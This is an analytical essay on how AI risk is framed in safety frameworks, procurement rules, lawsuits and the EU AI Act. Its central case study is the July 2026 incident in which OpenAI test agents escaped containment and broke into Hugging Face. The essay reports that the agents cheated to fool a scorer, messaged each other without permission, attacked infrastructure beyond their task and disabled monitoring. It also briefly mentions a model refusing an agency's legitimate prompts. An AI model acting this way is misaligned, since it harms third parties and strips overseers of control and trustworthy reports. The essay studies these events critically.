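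Even definitions of dangerous capabilities refer to a model's surroundings. In September 2026 OpenAI placed Astra in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity, the first model it had put there. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". An earlier version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defined the risk of misalignment by a level of reasoning at which a model could undermine human control without further mitigations. If an ability is dangerous only with certain tools, or only without certain safeguards, the developer has a reason to work on the tools and safeguards as well as the model.

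The measures are therefore mixed in kind. Google DeepMind suggested in 2025 that automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning could be a first response to misalignment, which is an operator control for a risk named after a model property. OpenAI's framework has separate standards for misuse and for a "misaligned model" that gets around human oversight. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that neither standard makes clear how much assurance is enough. A developer could meet such a standard with many different measures, or with weak ones.

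A new version of a safety framework can change its risk categories, its required measures or both. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from April 2026, merged misalignment with the risks of AI that can do machine-learning research. It also raised the security requirements for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. The merger could be only a relabelling, since staff could run the same tests under a new heading, but meeting the security requirements takes actual work.

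Anthropic has restructured its policy even more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version matched capability levels with required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is organized around a safety roadmap, risk reports, outside review and governance, with notes on the old levels in an appendix. To learn whether the new structure affected safety, one would have to compare the safeguards on models released before and after the rewrite.

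The frameworks commit companies to less than their length suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%. The scores don't measure whether companies followed their frameworks, and they predate the 2026 versions from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

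Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which leaves them free to do nothing. In the software design experiments, the words "requirements" and "ideas" led to different designs. The same difference in obligation probably matters more in AI risk frameworks than whether they call the risk "misalignment" or "missing oversight".

Stelling and colleagues also found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and that companies typically described research they hoped to do. Frameworks define both misuse and loss-of-control risks by a model's capabilities, so that definition alone cannot explain why measures against loss of control lag behind. A more likely reason is that companies can deal with misuse by borrowing filters and computer security from older fields, while nobody has a proven method for keeping a capable model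 under control.

OpenAI has since begun to organize its safeguards by where a model is running. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) pairs research with sandboxes, internal use with alignment tests and close monitoring, and public release with protection against misuse and misalignment. The company had announced in August, a month after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, that it would revise its framework to better reflect the environments models operate in (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

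## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws, AI agents left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on July 21.

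OpenAI both trained and ran the models, so it could change either the models or the conditions around them. The incident also left dated records of how people described it, what OpenAI did about it and what public officials asked for, so readers can check which came first.

### "Rogue", "misaligned" or badly contained

The day after the disclosure, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported that the agent "ran amok" during a security test. Specialists disagreed about whether "rogue" was the right word. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejects it because the agent did what OpenAI had asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thinks the word fits behavior that strayed so far from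 what OpenAI intended, provided nobody takes it to mean that the model had malicious goals of its own. Yet his advice to OpenAI is about control: "You have to be able to contain it."

Others blamed the people running the test. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards because a filter that blocks dangerous requests would hide how capable the model is. Cools, an expert quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), called this "a human decision". Another expert quoted there, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University, stressed that the system had carried out the hack "all by itself". Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, quotes two security specialists who sided with Cools. Dan Guido of Trail of Bits called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and Jake Williams of IANS Research suspected that OpenAI had built its sandbox wrong.

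OpenAI's description of the incident changed over the summer. OpenAI (2026) first described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. On August 26, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) called their actions "misaligned" with their assigned tasks and listed four contributing patterns. The agents cheated to get higher scores, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. The post also listed missing safeguards as a factor, because OpenAI had not applied the protections it uses for customers to all of its internal tests. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had concluded the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

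There is good evidence for both halves of that conclusion. During one of the training runs behind the model that did most of the hacking, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. This tendency is a trait of the model, but its effects also depend on how the model is deployed. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models attack infrastructure outside their task. It found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, which don't change the model's weights, could cut the rate by more than a factor of 100. The large drop suggests that the trait was far more dangerous in the test than it would have been in the product, although the reduction may be smaller in other cases.

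All of these descriptions leave out some decisions by OpenAI's staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Someone who hears only that a model went rogue, or that a sandbox leaked, has no reason to ask why the test continued.

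### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first statement suggested that the models broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different motive. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of what agents had thought and done.

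To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a flag, a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into the target program. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, and the agents could have passed with the ones they already had.

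Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The best remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they wanted only the answers, keeping the answers out of reach might have been enough. If they were looking for a way past a test they couldn't pass honestly, it makes more sense to remove the impossible tasks and reward a model for saying that it is stuck. In its August post, OpenAI promises something close to the second remedy, with more use of graders that reward models for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI drew partly on METR's work for its own report, so this diagnosis may well have influenced the measure. If so, however, it did this by supplying new facts, like the background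 information in the accident reports that construction staff read.

METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task, so missing context can't explain why they joined. A few agents refused, including one that wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part.

METR's report explains a great deal about why agents cheat but very little about how to build a better sandbox, partly because of what OpenAI had agreed to let METR study. The agreement listed seven questions. Six were about the models, such as what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI's planned fixes and how well its safeguards worked were out of scope.

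### Klonick's case against the kill switch

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, argues that the popular description of the incident leads legislators to the wrong law. Klonick says OpenAI's disclosure turned an apology into an advertisement by describing models capable and persistent enough to fight their way out of containment. Klonick sees in the incident what the historian Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype", criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps promote its products. Klonick doesn't accuse OpenAI of staging the incident.

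Klonick thinks the incident revealed an ordinary company cutting corners. OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly, and exposed another company to harm, and no outside body was overseeing its tests. Klonick would therefore require companies to report incidents, submit their containment and testing to independent audits, meet security standards for internal tests, and pay for harm to third parties. Legislators who instead believe the machine is too powerful will want a way to turn it off. Most existing and proposed AI rules don't apply to models that a laboratory uses only internally, and this breach began during internal use.

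The choice also matters because laws are hard to undo. Klonick compares it to the rules behind website cookie notices, which remain in place even though people know they achieve little.

Klonick's main example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23. Lieu's office announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that an OpenAI model "recently went rogue" and that the bill addresses the problems this caused. The bill came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so it looks as though the description produced the bill.

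#### A bill from before the disclosure

No public description of the incident can have shaped the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Every page carries the drafting stamp "July 13, 2026 (1:07 p.m.)", three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The attack was still going on that day, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20. The bill fits Kingdon's account of solutions that are developed before the problem they are later attached to.

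The incident may still have affected when the sponsors introduced the bill and how much support it attracted. Klonick describes Washington as using the incident to revive interest in AI legislation, which could be true even though a draft already existed. The idea of a rogue AI is much older than July 2026, and the draft defined a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Klonick's broader complaint, that a long tradition of warnings about overpowerful machines favors blunt remedies, could therefore be right even though this incident did not inspire the bill.

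But the sponsors had other reasons to write the bill. In June the Trump administration had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, and Lieu's office complained that the government had to use an export law "awkwardly" to do this. A legislator could want a clearer legal power without believing that models rebel. An off switch was also popular with voters, according to the AI Policy Institute poll that Lieu's office cited.

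#### A control defended as an answer to rogue models

Nearly everything in Lieu's bill is an operator control rather than a requirement for better training or tests of a model's honesty. This suggests that describing a risk as a trait of the model doesn't necessarily lead people to change models. Under the bill, large AI companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts, and shut the system down. The government would also consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model or returning to an earlier version. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for a company that disobeyed.

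The bill's supporters used both descriptions. Lieu spoke of rogue models, while Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared the bill to brakes and said "control systems" had helped earlier technologies earn trust. Lieu's office said the bill was for cases where a deployed model "goes rogue or has insufficient guardrails".

Klonick and the sponsors therefore disagree mostly about which demands to make of companies, and even there they overlap. The bill would make companies report a serious incident within 15 days, and incident reporting is also on Klonick's list. The bill also provides for audits, though only to confirm that a company has carried out a shutdown order. It has no rules on containment during tests and does not make companies liable to third parties.

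Klonick has a stronger argument in the bill's definitions than in its origins. A "covered incident" must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in at Hugging Face began in a structured test, so the bill might not apply to the incident its sponsors used to promote it. The government could reply that the exemption ended when the agents left the test environment, since the bill defines red teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court might have to settle the question.

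A switch would also have done little in June, because OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test and decided not to. They didn't understand what the agents were doing. An outside auditor might have pressed them about it, which supports Klonick's preference for audits. However, OpenAI has since been developing tools to halt tests "quickly and conclusively", so its existing means of stopping them evidently fell short. Being able to shut a test down and knowing when to do it are both useful, and a law could require both.

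### OpenAI's plan in August

OpenAI's technical report lists 34 measures under four headings. The table shows how many it puts under each and where they mainly act.

| Heading | Measures | Examples | Where they act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and containment | 14 | Less access to the internet; stronger isolation; automated attacks on OpenAI's own defenses; tools to halt tests | Around the model |
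| Monitoring | 3 | Automated checks of models' reasoning and actions; alerts to staff at any hour | Around the model |
| Alignment | 13 | Training data about unauthorized access; training for honesty; tests of models that OpenAI never releases | Mostly in the model |
| Incident response | 4 | Rules on when to raise an alarm and who can stop a test | In the organization |

Half of the measures are operator controls, with OpenAI as the operator. Of the 13 alignment measures, nine change what models learn, three test the results, and one sets thresholds at which staff must step in during training. The thresholds could equally go under monitoring or incident response. As with the measures in published guidance, the count doesn't reflect how much work each measure takes.

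Someone who knew only that OpenAI had called its models "misaligned" would probably have expected more of the plan to be about training. Guido's "containment failure" would have been a better guide to the largest group of measures, but would not have suggested the alignment work. OpenAI's full explanation in August, in which it blamed both misalignment and missing safeguards, matches the plan well. But OpenAI published the explanation and the plan on the same day, so it could have written one to fit the other.

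OpenAI said in its July 21 statement that it had already introduced strict controls on its infrastructure, which slowed its research somewhat. It also promised better containment, monitoring and access controls, and said that the incident showed a need to strengthen alignment. The main kinds of measure were therefore in place or promised before OpenAI described the models as misaligned.

OpenAI writes that many of its alignment methods were "in development well before the incident". It was also already monitoring the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but not that of the agents in this test. The incident gave OpenAI a reason to extend work it had already begun. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

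Practical constraints also explain the order of events. Engineers can close a network route in a day, but training a model to distrust instructions from strangers takes longer. OpenAI began with quick repairs. After agents took over a shared software service, the company rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses on July 5 and 6, then resumed its tests on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet. A limit on refunds is safer than a sandbox because it has one simple function, while a sandbox has to block routes that its builders haven't thought of. A more capable model will find more of these routes, so the strength of an operator control can depend on how capable the model is.

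Besides renaming things, OpenAI locked away the model that had done most of the hacking and paused part of the training of models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run for such models was still on hold in late August. The report describes some of the other measures as under development.

OpenAI could have chosen either kind of measure, but it built both. This counts against the idea that calling a risk "misalignment" crowds out controls around the model. The plan doesn't rule out a smaller effect, such as a shift in spending between the two, because it gives no budget for its four headings.

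### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. The complaint alleges that the company developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices, Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The headline of CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) still uses the word "rogue", although the article's summary attributes the hack to a lack of safeguards.

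Bonta has a legal reason to describe the incident this way. A state can't sue a model. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the case relies on a law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance rules, which cover interference with rights a community shares. Both require Bonta to show what the company did. The complaint says, for example, that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

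Even so, the complaint accuses OpenAI of building "dangerous models" that cheat, ignore instructions and try to deceive the systems monitoring them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring. Because the case is about deceptive promises, evidence that the models are dangerous counts against OpenAI for calling them safe. The models' traits make the operator look more to blame, which is the opposite of what Singhal fears.

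Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two OpenAI entities in the case. Other states described the problem in much the same way but made different demands. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that a coalition of 15 states blamed a lack of "adequate safeguards or oversight" and demanded transparency and accountability.

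OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by describing the incident as an alignment problem. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had worked to address "misaligned model activity" and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. This description helps a defendant, because it is harder to blame one company for a problem the whole industry shares than for safeguards it chose to switch off. OpenAI had been calling the models' behavior misaligned since August, before Bonta's office announced its investigation in September, so it did not adopt the description for the lawsuit.

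## What buyers of AI ask for

California sued OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face, but a buyer can make demands earlier, before it pays. A buyer as large as the US government can make the same demand of many suppliers at once. Its purchasing rules are public, so anyone can read how officials described AI risk. Finding out what agencies then bought is much harder.

### From the tender to the monthly check

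A public purchase often begins with a tender, an invitation to suppliers to bid. Suppose the shop bought its refund agent this way and asked for "a model that resists manipulation". In its questionnaire, the shop would probably ask bidders for test scores, red-teaming results and a model card, the developer's summary of a model's training, test results and known risks. The contract might set a maximum failure rate. The shop would test the agent with hostile conversations before accepting it, and repeat them whenever the supplier changed the model.

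If the shop requested "an agent that the shop can limit and stop" in its tender, the questionnaire would cover who sets the permissions, what the logs record and how staff shut the agent off. The contract would guarantee access to those settings. As an acceptance test, the shop could attempt a refund above the limit, then press the off switch, time how long the agent kept working and check the logs.

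The first kind of test leaves more doubt. If the agent gets through 100 hostile conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, and that figure applies only to conversations like those in the test. A supplier that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass.

### The budget office's general rules

US federal rules are meant to keep vendors from preparing for the test. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Vought (2025), who heads the White House budget office, told agencies to run independent evaluations on data that the vendor cannot see and that resembles the data in actual use. Vendors must give agencies the access and time to do this, and contracts must let agencies keep monitoring the system, for instance every quarter. Vought also encourages agencies to require vendors to restore an earlier version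 if a new one performs badly.

The memo applies its extra risk requirements only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for a decision with serious effects, such as whether someone gets housing or credit. Whether a model is high-impact depends on how it is used, so the same model could be high-impact in a benefits office but not in a press office.

Much of the memo is about cost and dependence on suppliers. Agencies must make clear who owns their data and avoid "vendor lock-in", where switching suppliers becomes too expensive. Vought justifies these requirements on grounds of competition and cost, but they also matter for safety, since an agency that can't afford to leave a supplier will find it hard to stop using a model that misbehaves.

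### "Unbiased AI"

The budget office's next memo on buying AI based its requirements on traits of the model. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply it. Language models the government buys must be "truthful" when users ask for facts and must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The rule covers every language model an agency buys, however the agency will use it.

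To check whether a model is truthful and neutral, agencies must request four things from the vendor: its acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. None of these would prove that a model is neutral. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics, or for details of any training done abroad. Truthfulness is easier to test than neutrality, because people who agree on the facts may still disagree about which answer to a political question is neutral.

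The optional requests also include tools around the model, such as content filters, instructions the agency can add itself, and features that make the model cite its sources. As with OWASP's "rogue agents", officials named the problem after the model and listed some controls that work from outside it. In a footnote, Vought also considers the setting, and expects truthfulness to matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

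Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vought also told them to make the key requirements a condition of payment, so they could end a contract if a vendor refused to correct a violation.

### One clause in three versions

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies buy through, turned these principles into a contract clause and rewrote it twice in 2026. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), made both kinds of demand. Contractors had to try to keep the AI truthful and free of "ideological dogmas". They also had to give the government a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability", including a summary of the steps between a question and its answer.

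The June draft distinguished four kinds of company, each with its own duties. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists them as the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it for a particular use, and the service provider that delivers the finished product. With these definitions, a buyer could have addressed a demand about training to one company and a demand about permissions to another.

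GSA dropped all four definitions from the final clause, which took effect on October 19. Duties now pass to subcontractors that handle government data. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes an Nvidia executive who had argued over the summer that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia publishes its own models, so the change suits the company. The change also makes sense for a clause about protecting data, but it removes a distinction that would have helped buyers direct each demand to the company able to meet it.

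The phrase "unbiased AI principles" also mostly disappeared after several companies objected to it. The ban on building "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model mostly disappeared too. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure it to give accurate and objective answers. The change is partly in wording only, because the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". The government also gained more power to act on a bad result. The June draft let it suspend a model until the vendor fixed the problem, while the final clause allows suspension "at any time".

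The table sorts the main demands in these documents.

| Document | Traits of the model | Duties of the vendor | Duties and powers of the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget office memo, April 2025 | Performance that meets the agency's needs | Allow independent tests; in some contracts, give notice of new features | Test on its own data; monitor; set criteria for ending use |
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | Truthful and politically neutral | Supply a use policy, model documentation, user guides and a feedback channel | Write the principles into contracts; let staff report violations |
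| GSA clause, October 2026 | Accurate, objective and open about uncertainty | Make reasonable efforts to achieve this; report weakened safeguards within seven days | Run its own tests; suspend use at any time |

Every document includes requirements in all three columns. Officials who wrote about "unbiased" models still asked for paperwork and a way to complain, probably because a purchasing officer can check whether a document has arrived but cannot inspect a model's judgment. When a requirement depends on how the customer sets up the model, the final clause requires the contractor to supply guidance, documentation and "technical capability", according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

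### European clauses and British guidance

The European Union's model contract clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025, are voluntary. They come in a full version for systems that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act and a lighter version for the rest. Because the full version follows the act's requirements, it, like the act, mixes traits of the system, such as accuracy and robustness, with controls, such as automatic logs and human oversight. The supplier still has to build in those controls before the public body can use them.

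The clauses tie all of this to an intended purpose, which the parties write into an annex along with details like the level of accuracy and the oversight measures. A city buying an AI agent that refunds parking fines could set a maximum refund in the annex. The clauses add little if the annex just repeats the supplier's brochure.

UK guidance gives buyers more advice than contract wording. The government's 2025 *AI Playbook* tells departments to keep "meaningful human control" at the right stages and to involve purchasing staff from the start. This advice favors operator controls. A procurement policy note suggests asking bidders whether they will use AI to deliver a service and whether they used it to write the bid. Buyers can learn from these questions whether AI is involved, but the questions don't require a better model or tighter limits. In *Buying AI* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute,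 a British research body, reviewed the guidance available to local councils and found that, taken together, it did not clearly explain how to buy AI in the public interest.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A contract can also limit what the customer may do with a model. Such a limit works only if the customer keeps a promise, so it is neither a trait of the model nor a technical control. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic fell out over two such limits.

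The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Defense Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

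Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the proposed limits came from knowing "how these particular models behave". On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address some of what AI makes possible. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values, a reason that would still apply to a perfectly reliable model.

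The department's argument was about authority. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but told the company that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Unlike a government, a supplier's chief executive can't be voted out, and a commander who relies on a tool has reason to worry about needing its maker's consent. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier if it wanted to.

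In practice the department already had most of the control. The court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude. The government version included a monitor, but it only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not read, and could not block anything.

A customer might care about a supplier's choices in building a model, including any limits built into it, even when the supplier cannot reach the model after delivery. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests malice.

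#### The label came after the decision

On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage what they sell, and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The government gave its full reasons in a four-page memo that came after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged.

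At a meeting three days before the ban, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not call it unsafe. He also threatened to give Anthropic one of two opposite labels. The department could name the company a supply chain risk, or declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. This sequence fits the rival account, in which the choice comes before the description. But the chosen label still had large effects, because it gave the department a legal basis for excluding the company.

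The two court cases had different outcomes. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the department had made two designations under separate statutes. On August 27 the California court struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. The judge doubted that the fear of sabotage was genuine because the department had kept negotiating for a contract after the ban.

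On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, two judges had suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic's lack of access to delivered models doesn't fully answer the worry about manipulation, because a developer makes its design choices before delivery. But all such models are unpredictable, so unpredictability can't explain why the department excluded only Claude.

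The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

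Other parts of the government are still buying Claude. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that on October 27, GSA announced a new agreement giving federal agencies a 40% discount. Both buyers were dealing with the same company and family of models, so Claude's traits cannot explain why one excluded it and the other negotiated a discount.

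#### A ban on refusals that stopped at the weights

GSA's March draft extended the department's position to civilian agencies. It gave the government a license for "any lawful Government purpose" and stated that an AI system "must not refuse" a request because of the vendor's own policies. But it added that this did not require the vendor to retrain the model or change its weights. A vendor could therefore have complied by switching off a filter or waiving its usage policy, without removing the refusals the model had learned in training.

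GSA released this draft a week after the ban on Anthropic, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes the timing. But the idea predated the ban, since Hegseth had ordered an "any lawful use" term into his department's AI contracts on January 9. After companies protested, the June draft withdrew the broad license and limited the government to the purposes named in each contract.

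### When a city buys AI

Few buyers have the bargaining power of the Defense Department. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed employees of seven US cities about how their cities acquire AI. They found that cities often acquire it without a conventional purchasing process, for example through a free trial or a purchase too small to need a tender. In those cases nobody sends the vendor a questionnaire or negotiates a clause that could include either description of the risk.

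City staff also struggled to get information from vendors. This is a particular problem for demands about the model, because a city can't test an accuracy claim without data, time and expertise. Demands about controls look easier, because many cities already ask software suppliers similar questions about passwords and data storage. As with NIST's control overlays, the familiar form may favor operator controls because it already has fields for them.

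Cities have tried to gain bargaining power by acting together. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that began in San José, California, publishes a standard fact sheet for vendors to describe a system's training data, performance and limits. A vendor that might ignore one small city's form has more reason to complete one that many customers use.

### Changed documents and changed purchases

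The interviews show how purchasing works but do not compare what cities bought before and after adopting new wording. The federal documents do not make this comparison either. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) wrote the unbiased AI principles into its instructions for purchasing staff, which is evidence that the budget office's memo changed another document. Showing that the memo changed a purchase would require a rejected bid, a failed test or a canceled contract.

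GSA's clause is too recent for there to be much evidence of its effects. The agency planned to add it in November to its schedule contracts, the standing agreements through which many agencies buy. Even a signed clause may have no effect if nobody uses the rights it grants. An agency could have the right to test a model but never test it, or the right to suspend the model but no plan for working without it. Useful evidence would include test results that agencies acted on and the permissions they gave each system before and after the clause took effect.

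Price may change how agencies use AI sooner than any of this wording will. GSA's new agreement with Anthropic charges by the amount of text the model processes, while the old one charged $1 per user. Wilkinson reports that analysts consider such costs hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. Agencies therefore have a financial reason, separate from safety, to cap usage, though a cap would also limit how long a malfunctioning agent could keep running.

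## How laws and public bodies name AI risk

Unlike a purchasing clause, which binds only the companies that want a customer's business, a law can bind a whole market. A law also describes a risk and sets out the remedies in the same text. If describing a risk as a property of models led people to work mainly on models, laws that define AI risk by a model's capabilities would mostly require changes to models.

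### One model, two sets of duties

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines a *systemic risk* as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The risk must also have a significant impact on the European market, through the models' reach or harm to things like public health and security. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer therefore has to compare its model with the most advanced models, regardless of how any one customer uses it.

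Because capabilities are hard to measure, *Article 51* of the EU AI Act also sets a threshold for computation. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The threshold doesn't depend on what a customer connects to the model, whether a greeting-card website or a company's bank account.

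The EU AI Act's rules for *high-risk* systems depend on how a system is used. The act lists hiring as a high-risk use, but not handling refunds. If the shop used the model behind its refund agent to screen job applicants, it would become the deployer of a high-risk system. Under *Article 26*, it would have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with real authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the shop had reason to think the system was dangerous, it would have to stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities. These are mostly operator controls, and they would apply regardless of how much computation it took to train the model.

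The EU AI Act defines models with systemic risk by their capabilities, but the duties this definition triggers include securing computers and writing procedures as well as studying the model. *Article 55* requires developers of these models to test them, including with hostile prompts, and to report serious incidents. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack, and assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use. A developer could reduce a risk by retraining the model, restricting access to it or monitoring its use. *Recital 114*, part of the act's explanatory introduction, gives risk-management policies as another example.

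The definition has a clearer effect on who must act. The developer must address systemic risk, even if the harm happens at a customer's office, while the deployer must fulfill the Article 26 duties. The act calls both "operators", along with importers and distributors, so readers can't tell from that word alone who is responsible. The category also helps determine the regulator. The Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems.

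### A ban based on outputs

Since December 2, 2026, the act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material because their developers did not add reasonable safeguards.

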